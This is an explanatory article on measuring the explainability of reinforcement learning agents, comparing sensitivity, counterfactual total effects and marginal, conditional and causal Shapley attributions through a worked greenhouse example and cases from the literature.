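# Measuring the explainability of reinforcement learning agents: causal attribution metrics and their validity

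## What an explanation score can be about

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. An agent that plays a video game might observe the screen, move a paddle and gain a point. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that bring a high return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

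Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to an action or to a probability for each available action. The policy is often a neural network. Many training methods also learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. An agent can act well on poor estimates as long as the best action still has the highest Q-value.

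States usually break down into state features, such as the speed of a car or the height of a ball on the screen. Someone who asks why an agent braked wants to know which features made the difference, and they can't read that directly from a network's parameters, which may number in the millions. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to answer such questions. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no consensus on how to classify them. The survey classifies methods by what they explain (the whole policy, one sequence of play, or a single choice of action) and how they explain it. Some policies, such as a short list of rules, are readable by design. Post-hoc methods compute an explanation for a finished policy, usually an opaque one. A common form of post-hoc explanation is the attribution, a set of numbers for how much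 each feature, moment or link contributed to an action or a result.

The same policy in the same state can yield several different sets of attribution scores, all correct, because each set measures something different.

### Observing and intervening

Explanation scores are often meant to be causal weights, which measure how much the action or result would change if a feature changed, rather than which features and actions occur together. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with scurvy. Ships' records might show that sailors who eat fruit seldom fall ill, but those sailors may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being officers with drier cabins. A ship's doctor wants to know how healthy the crew would be if everyone had to eat fruit. P(Y | X = fruit) is the distribution of health among sailors who happened to eat fruit, and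 P(Y | do(X = fruit)) is the distribution when someone intervenes to set the diet.

A structural causal model consists of one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the scurvy model, fruit prevents scurvy only by raising vitamin C, so fruit does not appear in the equation for scurvy. Its direct effect, measured with vitamin C held fixed, is therefore zero, but its total effect, which includes the change in vitamin C, is to protect the sailors from scurvy.

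A greenhouse gives a case small enough to work out by hand. The agent observes sunlight s1, air temperature s2 and the reading of a second light sensor s3, all as deviations from their averages. Its policy sets the cooling power to

a = 3·s1 + 1·s2 + 0·s3.

The greenhouse has equations of its own:

s2 = 2·s1 + u  and  s3 = s1.

Here u stands for everything other than sunlight that warms or cools the air, and it varies independently of sunlight. Sunlight has variance 1 and u has variance 4. The state to explain is (1, 2, 1), a bright and warm moment when u is zero. The action in this state is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5.

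A high reading on the second sensor, s3, is a good reason to expect strong cooling, because it always means strong sunlight. But shining a torch on that sensor alone does not change the cooling power. Whether s3 deserves any credit for the cooling power of 5 depends on which of these facts the explanation is about.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

To judge whether a weight is correct, one has to know what it is meant to explain. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three targets: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour (in particular the return), and predictions of those outcomes, made by the agent or by an observer.

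Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the sign reads "right, 10 miles", and the car turns right. At the next it reads "left, 2 miles", and the car turns left and arrives. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length. The car loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. They then divide the credit between arrow and distance using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total.

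At the first junction, the behaviour explanation gives the arrow and the distance +0.25 each, because together they raise the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The outcome explanation gives both features zero, because the car collects 8 whichever way it turns. The prediction explanation gives both −0.25, because a sign reading "10 miles" lowers the forecast return from an average of 8.5 to 8. The three explanations score the same features in the same state differently, and all three are correct.

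As with the greenhouse's second sensor, distance can get credit even if the car simply follows arrows. It gets +0.25 here because, on this route, a distance of 10 miles always comes with a right-hand arrow, so either feature is enough to identify the action. If we instead assume that the car guesses whenever it cannot see the arrow, the arrow gets the full 0.5 and distance gets zero.

Noughts and crosses (Tic-Tac-Toe) shows the difference between explaining outcomes and explaining predictions more clearly. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero from every position it can reach. Beechey and colleagues take a position in which the agent must block or lose. The outcome explanation gives the largest weights to the opponent's two marks, as one would hope. The prediction explanation gives all nine squares zero because no square helps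 to forecast a result that never varies, not because the agent is ignoring the board.

An attribution computed on a Q-value explains a prediction, but it is easy to mislabel as an explanation of why the agent moved left. A feature that raises the Q-values of all actions equally changes the prediction but not the agent's choice. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work that applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning often left unclear what was being explained, and none of it explained outcomes.

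An agent's high score is also weak evidence that its predictions are accurate, and so a poor reason to trust an explanation drawn from them. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions, and practise inside it. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five such agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The agent Simulus had scored 20.8, but the new policy trained inside its world model scored −11.6 in the real game. For another agent, STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21.0. In the frames the models generated, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason. These figures rest on one training run per agent, but for the four agents that Lu and colleagues tested more widely, the gap reappeared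 in at least 22 of 26 Atari games. They suspect that the model need only be accurate near the situations the current policy visits, but their follow-up test only partly supports this.

### What would make a weight correct

Even when an explanation targets behaviour, such as why the greenhouse agent chose 5, the weight it gives a feature could be right by any of three standards. The input-output standard concerns whether changing that feature alone changes the policy's action. The environment standard concerns how the world works. The internal standard concerns what the network computes between input and output.

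The three standards differ in the greenhouse example. By the input-output standard, s3 is irrelevant. By the environment standard, sunlight warms the air, and would do so even if the policy ignored temperature. The policy's formula is not enough to apply the internal standard, because two networks can produce the same output for every input but compute it differently. One might compute 3·s1 and s2 in separate units and add them, while another might first compute s2 − s1 and then add 4·s1.

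A good score under one standard supports a claim under another only if someone gives a reason to expect the two standards to agree. The literature has clear examples of each kind of mismatch.

An explanation score can be about an agent's policy or about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate a similar choice with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. An attribution that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index zero, while one that preserves them gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend both. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to. In their test on real loan data, resetting the features picked by the correlation-breaking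 attribution lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those picked by the other. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model. In a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the correlation-preserving attribution recovered more of the 40.

Both kinds of attribution seem to have their uses, but the gene result does not justify calling correlational credit causal. Spreading credit over correlated genes puts more of the true causes on the list, but it also adds genes that are only correlated with them. Researchers can rarely avoid choosing between the two kinds, since according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) they coincide only when the features are mutually independent.

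Pong shows the effect of this mismatch in a trained agent. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation above 99% between the two. Importance maps for ordinary deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a reviewer who checked the maps against the rules of Pong would have accepted them. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, the agents' scores dropped to the level of random play, because the agents had relied on the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) attributes the difference between ball and paddle to the game's true causal relations, since an agent that tracks the ball keeps playing well when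 the opponent's behavior changes.

Published work does use that kind of check. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out to find which features "truly matter for decisions". The method fits a model of the environment, which predicts the next state s′ from the current state and action, and scores feature i by the average size of the gradient, E[|∂s′/∂s_i|]. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, pole angle gets the top score of 1.00, and the paper counts this as a success because it agrees with physics. But the policy affects the score only through the states and actions included in the average, so the 1.00 describes how the cart and pole move rather than how the agent makes decisions. An agent that ignored the pole's angle could receive much the same explanation.

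An explanation score can be about the function an agent computes or the mechanism that computes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves how little input-output behaviour can reveal about mechanism. It compares two small networks, one whose units feed back into one another and one that is a simple forward chain. For every input, their outputs have the same probability distribution at the moment they respond, so setting the input and reading the output at that moment gives no evidence about which network is being tested, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior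 unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Ordinary training seems to produce this ambiguity too, without deliberately constructed twins. He and colleagues also trained 30 networks on one task, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that was enough to carry the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

For reinforcement learning agents, the issue arises when we ask whether they plan. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that has no built-in model of the game but behaves like a planner. For instance, it does better when given extra time to compute. The paper does not treat this as proof of planning, because a complex set of learned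 rules of thumb could produce the same effect. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to decode which way the agent would later push a box off each square. These probes far outperformed probes that saw only the raw board. The researchers then altered the decoded plans inside the network and steered the agent into carrying out different ones. This is evidence under the internal standard, which a score computed from the agent's moves could not have provided.

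Examining a network's internals can still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerates the possible explanations of a tiny network trained to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true". Many different sub-networks reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and two rival algorithms scored perfectly on a test that intervenes on its internal states. A perfect internal score therefore means that an explanation fits, but other explanations may fit equally well.

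Under the input-output standard, an explanation can match all of an agent's logged behaviour and still describe the wrong function. Consider another greenhouse policy, 0·s1 + 1·s2 + 3·s3, which takes its light reading entirely from the second sensor. It sets the same cooling power as the original policy whenever the two light readings agree, so logs of normal operation cannot distinguish the two. Covering the second sensor would make their outputs differ.

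### Stating the measure

A good match between explanation and policy is usually called fidelity, or faithfulness. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the common way to measure it, which is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and see how far the agent's performance falls. This test can miss a feature that drives the agent's behaviour without affecting its performance, as in the earlier example of the road-sign car.

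Even when the target is settled, "fidelity" can refer to several formulas. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a faithfulness measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. It shows that three existing criteria rank explanations differently from one another. A report of "high fidelity" is therefore nearly uninformative unless it includes the formula.

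The measures in use fall into seven families.

| Family | Question | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Do the weights match the correct ones, in a case where someone knows them? | Whichever target and standard supplied the answer |
| Masking | Does the action, or the score, change when someone blanks out the features marked important? | The policy's input-output function, or its outcomes |
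| Network randomisation | Does the explanation change when random numbers replace what the network learned? | Whether the explanation depends on training at all |
| Environment change | Does the agent respond to an altered environment as the explanation implies? | The policy's input-output function, in situations that training did not cover |
| Change of return | How much reward does the agent lose when it acts differently at the moments marked important? | Outcomes |
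| Imitation | How often does a simpler model choose the same action as the policy? | Behaviour, in the states that the comparison covers |
| Human performance | Do people predict, judge or correct the agent better with the explanation than without it? | The explanation's usefulness to a person |

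## Computing causal weights for state features

Researchers commonly compute a state feature's weight in one of three ways. They change the feature and hold everything else fixed, change it and let its effects on the other features follow, or compare the policy's behavior when the feature's value is given and when it is withheld, then divide the difference among the features. On the greenhouse agent, these methods produce four different sets of weights, because researchers disagree about how the third method should represent a withheld value.

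### Changing one feature and holding the rest

The simplest weight is sensitivity. Add a small amount δ to feature i, leave the other features alone, ask the policy for its new action, and divide the size of the change by δ:

sensitivity_i = | π(s with s_i + δ in place of s_i) − π(s) | / δ.

In the greenhouse state (1, 2, 1), the action is 5. Raising s1 from 1 to 1.1 changes the action to 3.3 + 2 = 5.3, an increase of 0.3, so sunlight has a weight of 3. The same test gives 1 for temperature and 0 for the second light sensor. The weights (3, 1, 0) are the policy's coefficients.

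The calculation requires only access to the policy. Saliency maps, which are heat maps showing how sensitive an output is to each pixel or feature, often use the same idea, with δ approaching zero so that the ratio becomes a gradient.

Sensitivity measures the direct effect of a feature, so it takes little compute, but the altered state may be one that never occurs. In the greenhouse, the state (1.1, 2, 1) gives two light sensors different readings, which never happens. A linear formula can handle such a state, but a neural network may produce almost any output for an input unlike those it trained on.

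Changing one feature at a time also misses features that back each other up. Suppose a car brakes when either of two obstacle sensors fires, and both are firing. Switching off either one alone doesn't stop the car from braking, so both get a weight of zero, even though the car would drive on if both were off.

### Letting the effects follow

If the sun had been brighter, the air would have been warmer too, and the agent would have responded to both. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, count both responses. Their method has four steps:

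1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, including the action.
2. Use logs of the agent's behaviour to fit an equation for each variable, of the form V = f(direct causes) + U, where U is noise.
3. For the state to explain, recover the noise by subtracting the fitted value from the observed one.
4. Set feature i to s_i + δ, keep the noise as it was, and recompute everything downstream.

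The weight is then

w_i = | a(after setting s_i to s_i + δ, same noise) − a | / δ.

In practice they compute this for a step up and a step down and take the average.

For the greenhouse, the recovered noise is u = 2 − 2·1 = 0. Setting s1 to 1.1 raises the temperature to 2.2 and the second sensor to 1.1. The action rises from 5 to 3.3 + 2.2 = 5.5, so sunlight has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Temperature doesn't affect either light reading, so its weight is still 1. The second sensor affects nothing, so its weight is still 0. The total effects are therefore (5, 1, 0). These are rates of change rather than shares of the action, so their sum of 6 need not equal the action of 5.

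Recovering the noise makes no difference in the greenhouse, where everything is linear. It matters in a small example that Wang and colleagues construct, in which the action depends on the square of one feature and that feature depends on another. With their constants and a step up of δ, the weight of the upstream feature is 5.88 + 8δ, compared with a plain sensitivity of 1. If the noise had been 0 at that moment instead of −0.14, the weight would have been 7 + 8δ for the same reading of the upstream feature. The weight is therefore specific to one moment, as it should be for a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened at that moment.

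The method can give a weight to a variable the policy never observes. In a simulated irrigation task, the policy sets the amount of water from humidity, crop weight and radiation. Rain isn't an input, but 70% of each day's humidity comes from rain, so rain gets a weight too.

Sensitivity measures how a policy's output responds to a change in one of its inputs, while the total effect, the measure Wang and colleagues propose, captures the response to a change in the world that produced that input. They call sensitivity "associational" and their own measure causal. This seems the wrong distinction, because editing an input and observing the output is also an intervention and doesn't rely on correlation. Their contrast between direct and total effects is better. They also note that the two measures agree when the feature affects no other feature, the policy is deterministic and there is no unobserved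 noise.

### A car and two distances

The paper's best illustration is a simulated car that must cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. Its state consists of its speed, distance from the start and distance to the end. The policy accelerates fully until the remaining distance is just enough to stop from top speed, then brakes fully. The action depends only on the distance to the end.

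A saliency method gives zero weight at every step to the car's position, measured as its distance from the start. But in the causal graph, position determines the remaining distance, so moving the car forward can trigger the brakes. Under the counterfactual method, position and remaining distance both peak at a weight of 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, around when the car starts to brake.

Both answers are defensible. An accident investigator who asks whether the car would have braked ten metres further on needs the total effect, and a weight of zero for position would make no sense. A mechanic deciding which sensor needs a backup needs the direct effect, because the car would drive the same with a broken position sensor as long as the remaining-distance sensor worked.

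The value 0.502 means little by itself. The action can only flip between full acceleration and full braking, so the size of the change is constant and the peak weight depends on δ. When Wang and colleagues increased δ, the peak fell and more steps had a non-zero weight. They warn against comparing weights computed with different values of δ, and suggest dividing all weights by the highest one, which makes every peak 1. It isn't clear which δ produced the 0.502, because one of their appendices gives δ for the car as 0.1 after normalisation, while another gives 0.01 of the range for continuous features.

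The direction of the causal arrow between position and remaining distance is also a choice. The two always add up to the length of the road, so each determines the other, and we could not identify the cause from any log of journeys. Wang and colleagues argue that position is the physical fact and remaining distance is a measurement derived from it. That is reasonable, but the weights depend heavily on this choice. In their results, the weight of the previous step's position also peaks at 0.502, while the weight of the previous step's remaining distance is always zero, even though the two carry the same information.

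### What the counterfactual method assumes

Wang and colleagues assume the causal graph is known, either from background knowledge or from a causal discovery algorithm, which infers arrows from statistical patterns in data. Errors in the graph cause errors in the weights. In the greenhouse, leaving out the arrow from sunlight to temperature cuts the weight of sunlight from 5 to 3. Reversing the arrow between sunlight and the second sensor gives that sensor a weight of 5, even though the wrong graph fits the logs perfectly.

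The recipe also fits an equation for the action, but calling the policy directly is better when it is available. In the greenhouse logs, s1 and s3 are always equal, so a regression can put the coefficient of 3 on either one, or split it between them, without losing accuracy.

Step 3 is a simple subtraction because the model assumes that noise is additive. Suppose that a closed vent multiplies the warming effect of sunlight by 1.5, so that the temperature is 3 instead of 2. The additive model treats the difference as noise, with u = 1. For s1 = 1.1, it predicts a temperature of 3.2 instead of the true 3.3, so it gives sunlight a weight of 5 instead of 6. Wang and colleagues suggest ways to relax the assumption, such as averaging over several possible values of the noise. They also concede that their models may work poorly on images, which have many features and complex interactions.

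Researchers who can run the environment can test some effects directly instead of inferring them all from old logs. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a method that adds a small random shift to each action during play and records the total reward. It then learns a simplified model with a single high-level cause that best accounts for the variation in reward. The method uses real interventions, but it explains the total reward, whereas the greenhouse question was about the action.

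### When the action does not change

Many agents choose from a short list of actions, and a small change to a feature usually leaves the choice as it was. The weight is then zero, just as it would be for a feature with no influence at all. Wang and colleagues ran into this in Blackjack, where the player's hand got a weight of zero at most steps because one point more or less rarely changed the decision to draw or stick. They therefore define a variant based on Q-values:

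w_i(Q) = | Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) | / δ,

where s′ and a′ are the state and action after the change and its effects. In Blackjack this variant picks up the importance of the hand.

The Q-value variant measures a feature's effect on predictions instead of behaviour, which can put the features in the wrong order. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider a single-step task with two features, S1 and S2, that range from −1 to 1, and the reward 100·S2 + a·S1. The best policy chooses a = 1 when S1 is positive and a = −1 when it is negative, so S2 does not affect the choice. But the Q-value changes by 100 per unit of S2 and by no more than 1 per unit of S1, so the variant ranks the irrelevant feature far above the relevant one. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based weight by default and the Q-value variant as a supplement. Taking the difference between the Q-values of two actions would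 also have removed the 100·S2 term.

### Earlier moments

The counterfactual method can also be applied to earlier time steps. Wang and colleagues link copies of the causal graph, one per time step, and assume that the same equations hold at every step. A change to an early feature or action then propagates through the linked graphs to the present action.

Suppose each unit of cooling in the greenhouse lowered the air temperature at the next step by 0.5. An extra unit of cooling one step ago would lower the present action by 0.5. An extra unit two steps ago would raise it by 0.25, because the agent would have cooled less at the step in between. The absolute value in the formula hides this difference in direction, so a reader who cares about it would need to keep the sign.

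In Blackjack, with the Q-value variant, past actions had more weight the closer they were to the final decision, while the weights of the player's hand and the dealer's card stayed flat. In a simulated Moon landing, the craft's previous angle generally had a higher weight than its current angle while the agent was slowing its descent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cascading effect of an earlier tilt on the rest of the trajectory, which a saliency map of the current state cannot show.

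### Sharing out the difference

The Shapley values from the road-sign example are computed differently. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953, and Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A bill needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it, but no party can pass it alone. If the parties join a coalition in random order, the second to join always provides the majority. Each party is equally likely to be second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, regardless of its number of seats.

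To explain a policy, the features take the place of the parties. A coalition C is a set of features whose values are known, and the characteristic function v(C) is what the policy would do if it knew only those values. With n features, the weight of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

summed over all coalitions C that leave out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For three features it is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 when i joins last.

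Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the weights add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same weight.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two characteristic functions, each feature's weight is the same weighted sum of its weights for the two.
- Nullity: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.

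Shapley values handle redundant features better than sensitivity does. If the two obstacle sensors in the earlier example fire independently, each half of the time, the car brakes with probability 0.75 when neither reading is known and with probability 1 once either is known to be positive. Each sensor then has a Shapley value of 0.125, whereas its sensitivity was zero.

Papers often cite the axioms as a reason to trust the weights, but the axioms apply to v, not to the policy. They don't specify how to choose v, and nearly all the disagreement is about that choice.

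### One characteristic function for each target

The framework of Beechey and colleagues, called SVERL, defines v separately for behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of action a over the states that match the current one on the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ].

Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy has the lowest mean squared error, relative to the original, of any policy that uses only C. For continuous actions, such as the cooling power in the greenhouse, the expected action replaces the probability.

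In one worked example, an agent moves clockwise around a grid of four squares, each with a number and a colour. On square 3, which is green, it moves north. If neither feature is known, the probability of moving north is 0.25. Knowing the number raises the probability to 1, because it identifies the square. Knowing only the colour raises it to 0.5, because square 4 is also green and the agent moves west from there. The number's weight is ½·(1 − 0.25) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.625, and the colour's weight is ½·(0.5 − 0.25) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.125. The two weights add up to 0.75, the full rise in probability.

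For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return when the agent acts on partial knowledge every time it visits the state in question and follows its normal policy everywhere else. Under this definition, accurate information can have a negative weight. In a second grid, the agent should move east from state 1 and north from all the others. From state 2, its return is 7 with full knowledge and 6.83 with none. Knowing only the y-coordinate lowers the return to 6.5, because state 1 has the same y-coordinate, so the agent moves east by mistake more often. The weight is about −0.17 for the y-coordinate and about +0.33 for the x-coordinate.

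For predictions, v(C) is the average estimated return over matching states. In a dice game that rewards a total of 10 or more, the agent may roll either die again. A roll of 3 and 6 has an estimated return of 0.67, against an overall average of 0.66. The 3 gets a weight of −0.22 and the 6 gets +0.23. These two large weights nearly cancel, so a prediction can be close to the average even when the features are important.

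Averaging such weights over many states does not usefully summarise a policy when the weights explain behaviour or predictions. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average weight of every feature is exactly zero when each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it, because the weights measure departures from an average and these cancel out.

The exact calculation soon takes too much computation as features are added, because n features form 2^n coalitions, about 69 billion for 36 features, and each requires an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to reproduce the policy's action probabilities while they hide random features from it. Many states look identical once some features are hidden, so the network learns the average of their action probabilities, which is v(C). A second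 network then learns to output the weights. In a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which still allows typical errors of up to 0.1. With 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about a million updates per network, but nobody can compute the correct weights for comparison. Continuous states remain difficult because the method requires knowing how often the agent visits each region.

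### What to put in place of an unknown feature

SVERL as described so far is a conditional method, the kind that preserves the correlations between features. The main alternative, the marginal method, breaks them by drawing the unknown features from their overall distribution:

conditional: v(C) = E[ π(S) | S_C = s_C ]

marginal: v(C) = E[ π(s_C, S_rest) ]

The two differ in the greenhouse because its features depend on one another. The table shows the expected action for every coalition in the state (1, 2, 1), assuming that sunlight and the noise u are normally distributed.

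| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | 5 | 3 |
| s2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| s3 | 5 | 0 |
| s1, s2 | 5 | 5 |
| s1, s3 | 5 | 3 |
| s2, s3 | 5 | 2 |
| all three | 5 | 5 |

In the conditional column, any coalition that contains s1 or s3 has a value of 5. Either light reading reveals the sunlight, and sunlight of 1 implies an expected temperature of 2, so the expected action is 3·1 + 2 = 5. Temperature alone gives less information about sunlight. Its variance is 4·1 + 4 = 8 and its covariance with sunlight is 2, so a temperature of 2 implies an expected sunlight of (2/8)·2 = 0.5. The expected action is then 3·0.5 + 2 = 3.5.

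The conditional weights follow from the formula:

- s1: (1/3)·5 + (1/6)·(5 − 3.5) + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·0 ≈ 1.92
- s2: (1/3)·3.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 ≈ 1.17
- s3: the same as s1, ≈ 1.92

In the marginal column, s1 always adds 3, s2 adds 2 and s3 adds 0, regardless of which features are already included, so the marginal weights are (3, 2, 0). For any linear policy, a feature's marginal weight is its coefficient times its distance from its average. Temperature has a weight of 2, twice its sensitivity, because it is 2 units above average. If sunlight were average, its weight would be zero, but its sensitivity would still be 3.

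Both sets add up to 5 and both satisfy the axioms, but the conditional weights make s3, which the policy ignores, a joint winner.

### The argument between the two

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard giving credit to an ignored input as an error. Their example is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, where both inputs record the same coin toss as 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the conditional method gives each input 0.25, and the marginal method gives 0.5 to x1 and nothing to x2. They distinguish between the true features of an object and the numbers fed into the algorithm, and they argue that one should intervene on the numbers to explain the algorithm. Intervening on some inputs leaves the others with their usual distribution, which gives the marginal formula.

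In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) calls the conditional method fundamentally flawed. He shows that, for two features, its weights are the average of the weights from two causal models, one in which the first feature affects the second and one in which the second affects the first. The weights therefore include both effects even when the features are only correlated.

Beechey and colleagues still prefer the conditional method. When features depend on one another, the marginal method gives the policy combinations of feature values that never occur, and they think its response to such undefined states is impossible to interpret. (Rozenfeld's example is a driver's licence held by someone under 16.) They also think that guaranteeing zero for an ignored feature matters little in practice, because trained networks use nearly every input to some degree. *ReShap* (2026), a method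 that distils a trained policy into an interpretable one, also uses the conditional method.

The worry about impossible inputs is serious, because a reinforcement learning agent trains only on the states it reaches and its behaviour elsewhere can be close to arbitrary, though Rozenfeld treats the worry as a practical matter of sparse data and poor extrapolation. Still, the conditional method has a worse problem for anyone who wants causal weights. The second greenhouse policy from earlier, 0·s1 + 1·s2 + 3·s3, acts the same as the first in every state that occurs, so its conditional weights are again (1.92, 1.17, 1.92), while its marginal weights are (0, 2, 3). Only the marginal weights show which sensor the greenhouse most needs to keep working. Conditional weights could hardly have distinguished the ball from the opponent's paddle in Pong either, since the two move almost in step.

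An "impossible" state may also be one that hasn't happened yet. Nobody had seen the greenhouse sensors disagree, but one will eventually break, and the readings could then disagree.

Conditional weights measure how much each reading helps an observer who knows the agent's habits predict the action. This is useful, for instance, to someone who has to monitor the agent with fewer sensors than it has. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms", and for their conditional version that warning should be taken literally.

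### Shapley values with a causal graph

Someone who wants the shares to add up and also wants sunlight to get credit for warming the air can combine the two ideas. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(C) as the expected output after an intervention in the world that sets the known features to their values:

v(C) = E[ f(X) | do(X_C = x_C) ].

In the greenhouse, setting s1 (sunlight) to 1 also warms the air and gives 5. Setting s2 (temperature) to 2 does not affect sunlight and gives 2, and setting s3 gives 0. The weights are (4, 1, 0). Sunlight's weight of 4 is the sum of a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 1. The full indirect effect is 2, but it counts only in the half of all orders where sunlight joins before temperature.

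Heskes and colleagues also discuss an asymmetric version that considers only the orders in which causes come before their effects. For the greenhouse it gives (5, 0, 0), because sunlight of 1 leads one to expect a temperature of exactly 2. They think people may prefer this kind of explanation for a chain of events in time, because people tend to blame the root cause. A weakness of the asymmetric version is that an arrow with no effect can still change the weights. For a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is true, each input normally gets 1/4 whenever the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes these weights to 0 and 1/2.

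Their example against marginal weights is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Marginal weights give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the model's prediction is also the same for both days. Both sides intervene, one on the season and the other on the model's inputs, and both can cite the same theory of causation to justify their choice.

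This has made the terminology confusing. "Interventional" usually means marginal, though causal Shapley values also involve interventions, and "observational" means conditional. "Off-manifold" (leaving the range of realistic states) also means marginal, while "on-manifold" (staying within it) means conditional. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels correctly in its formulas but swaps them in its abstract, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the label.

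### Four sets of weights for one action

| Method | s1 | s2 | s3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 | 0 | How much does the action change, per unit, if only this input changes? |
| Total effect | 5 | 1 | 0 | How much does the action change, per unit, if this feature changes in the greenhouse and its effects follow? |
| Marginal Shapley | 3 | 2 | 0 | How much of the 5 comes from this input being away from its average? |
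| Conditional Shapley | 1.92 | 1.17 | 1.92 | How much of the 5 could an observer have predicted thanks to this reading? |

All four rows are correct, but they are not interchangeable. An engineer deciding whether to remove the second sensor should look at its sensitivity, which is zero. An engineer estimating how a heatwave of unusually bright days would affect the electricity bill needs the value of 5. A weight can't be interpreted without knowing the target (action, return or prediction), the treatment of the other features, and either the size of δ or the set of states that defines the average. If the average covers only afternoons as bright and warm as this one, for example, the expected action is already 5 and every marginal weight is zero.

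Published work often omits the question, and some questions can't be answered by weights for a single action. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of all requests. The song is an acceptable choice each time, but it is played too often. Rachum and colleagues propose to define such a pattern as a number computed from the whole policy, such as the average probability of playing that song over a fixed set of requests, and to explain why that number is high. They suggest that SVERL's outcome weights could be adapted by replacing the return with this number, but they have not yet built such a method.

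## Checking weights against a known answer

Anyone can check the greenhouse weights by hand, because the policy is a one-line formula. With a large network and a causal graph learned from logs, a bug or a poor approximation can produce weights that look just as sensible. Researchers look for such errors by running the method on a case where they know the ground truth, the correct attribution. The procedure has four steps:

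1. Build a policy or an environment whose dependencies the tester can write down exactly.
2. Add variables that have no influence but are correlated with variables that do.
3. Compute the weights as one would for an ordinary agent.
4. Score the weights against the known dependencies.

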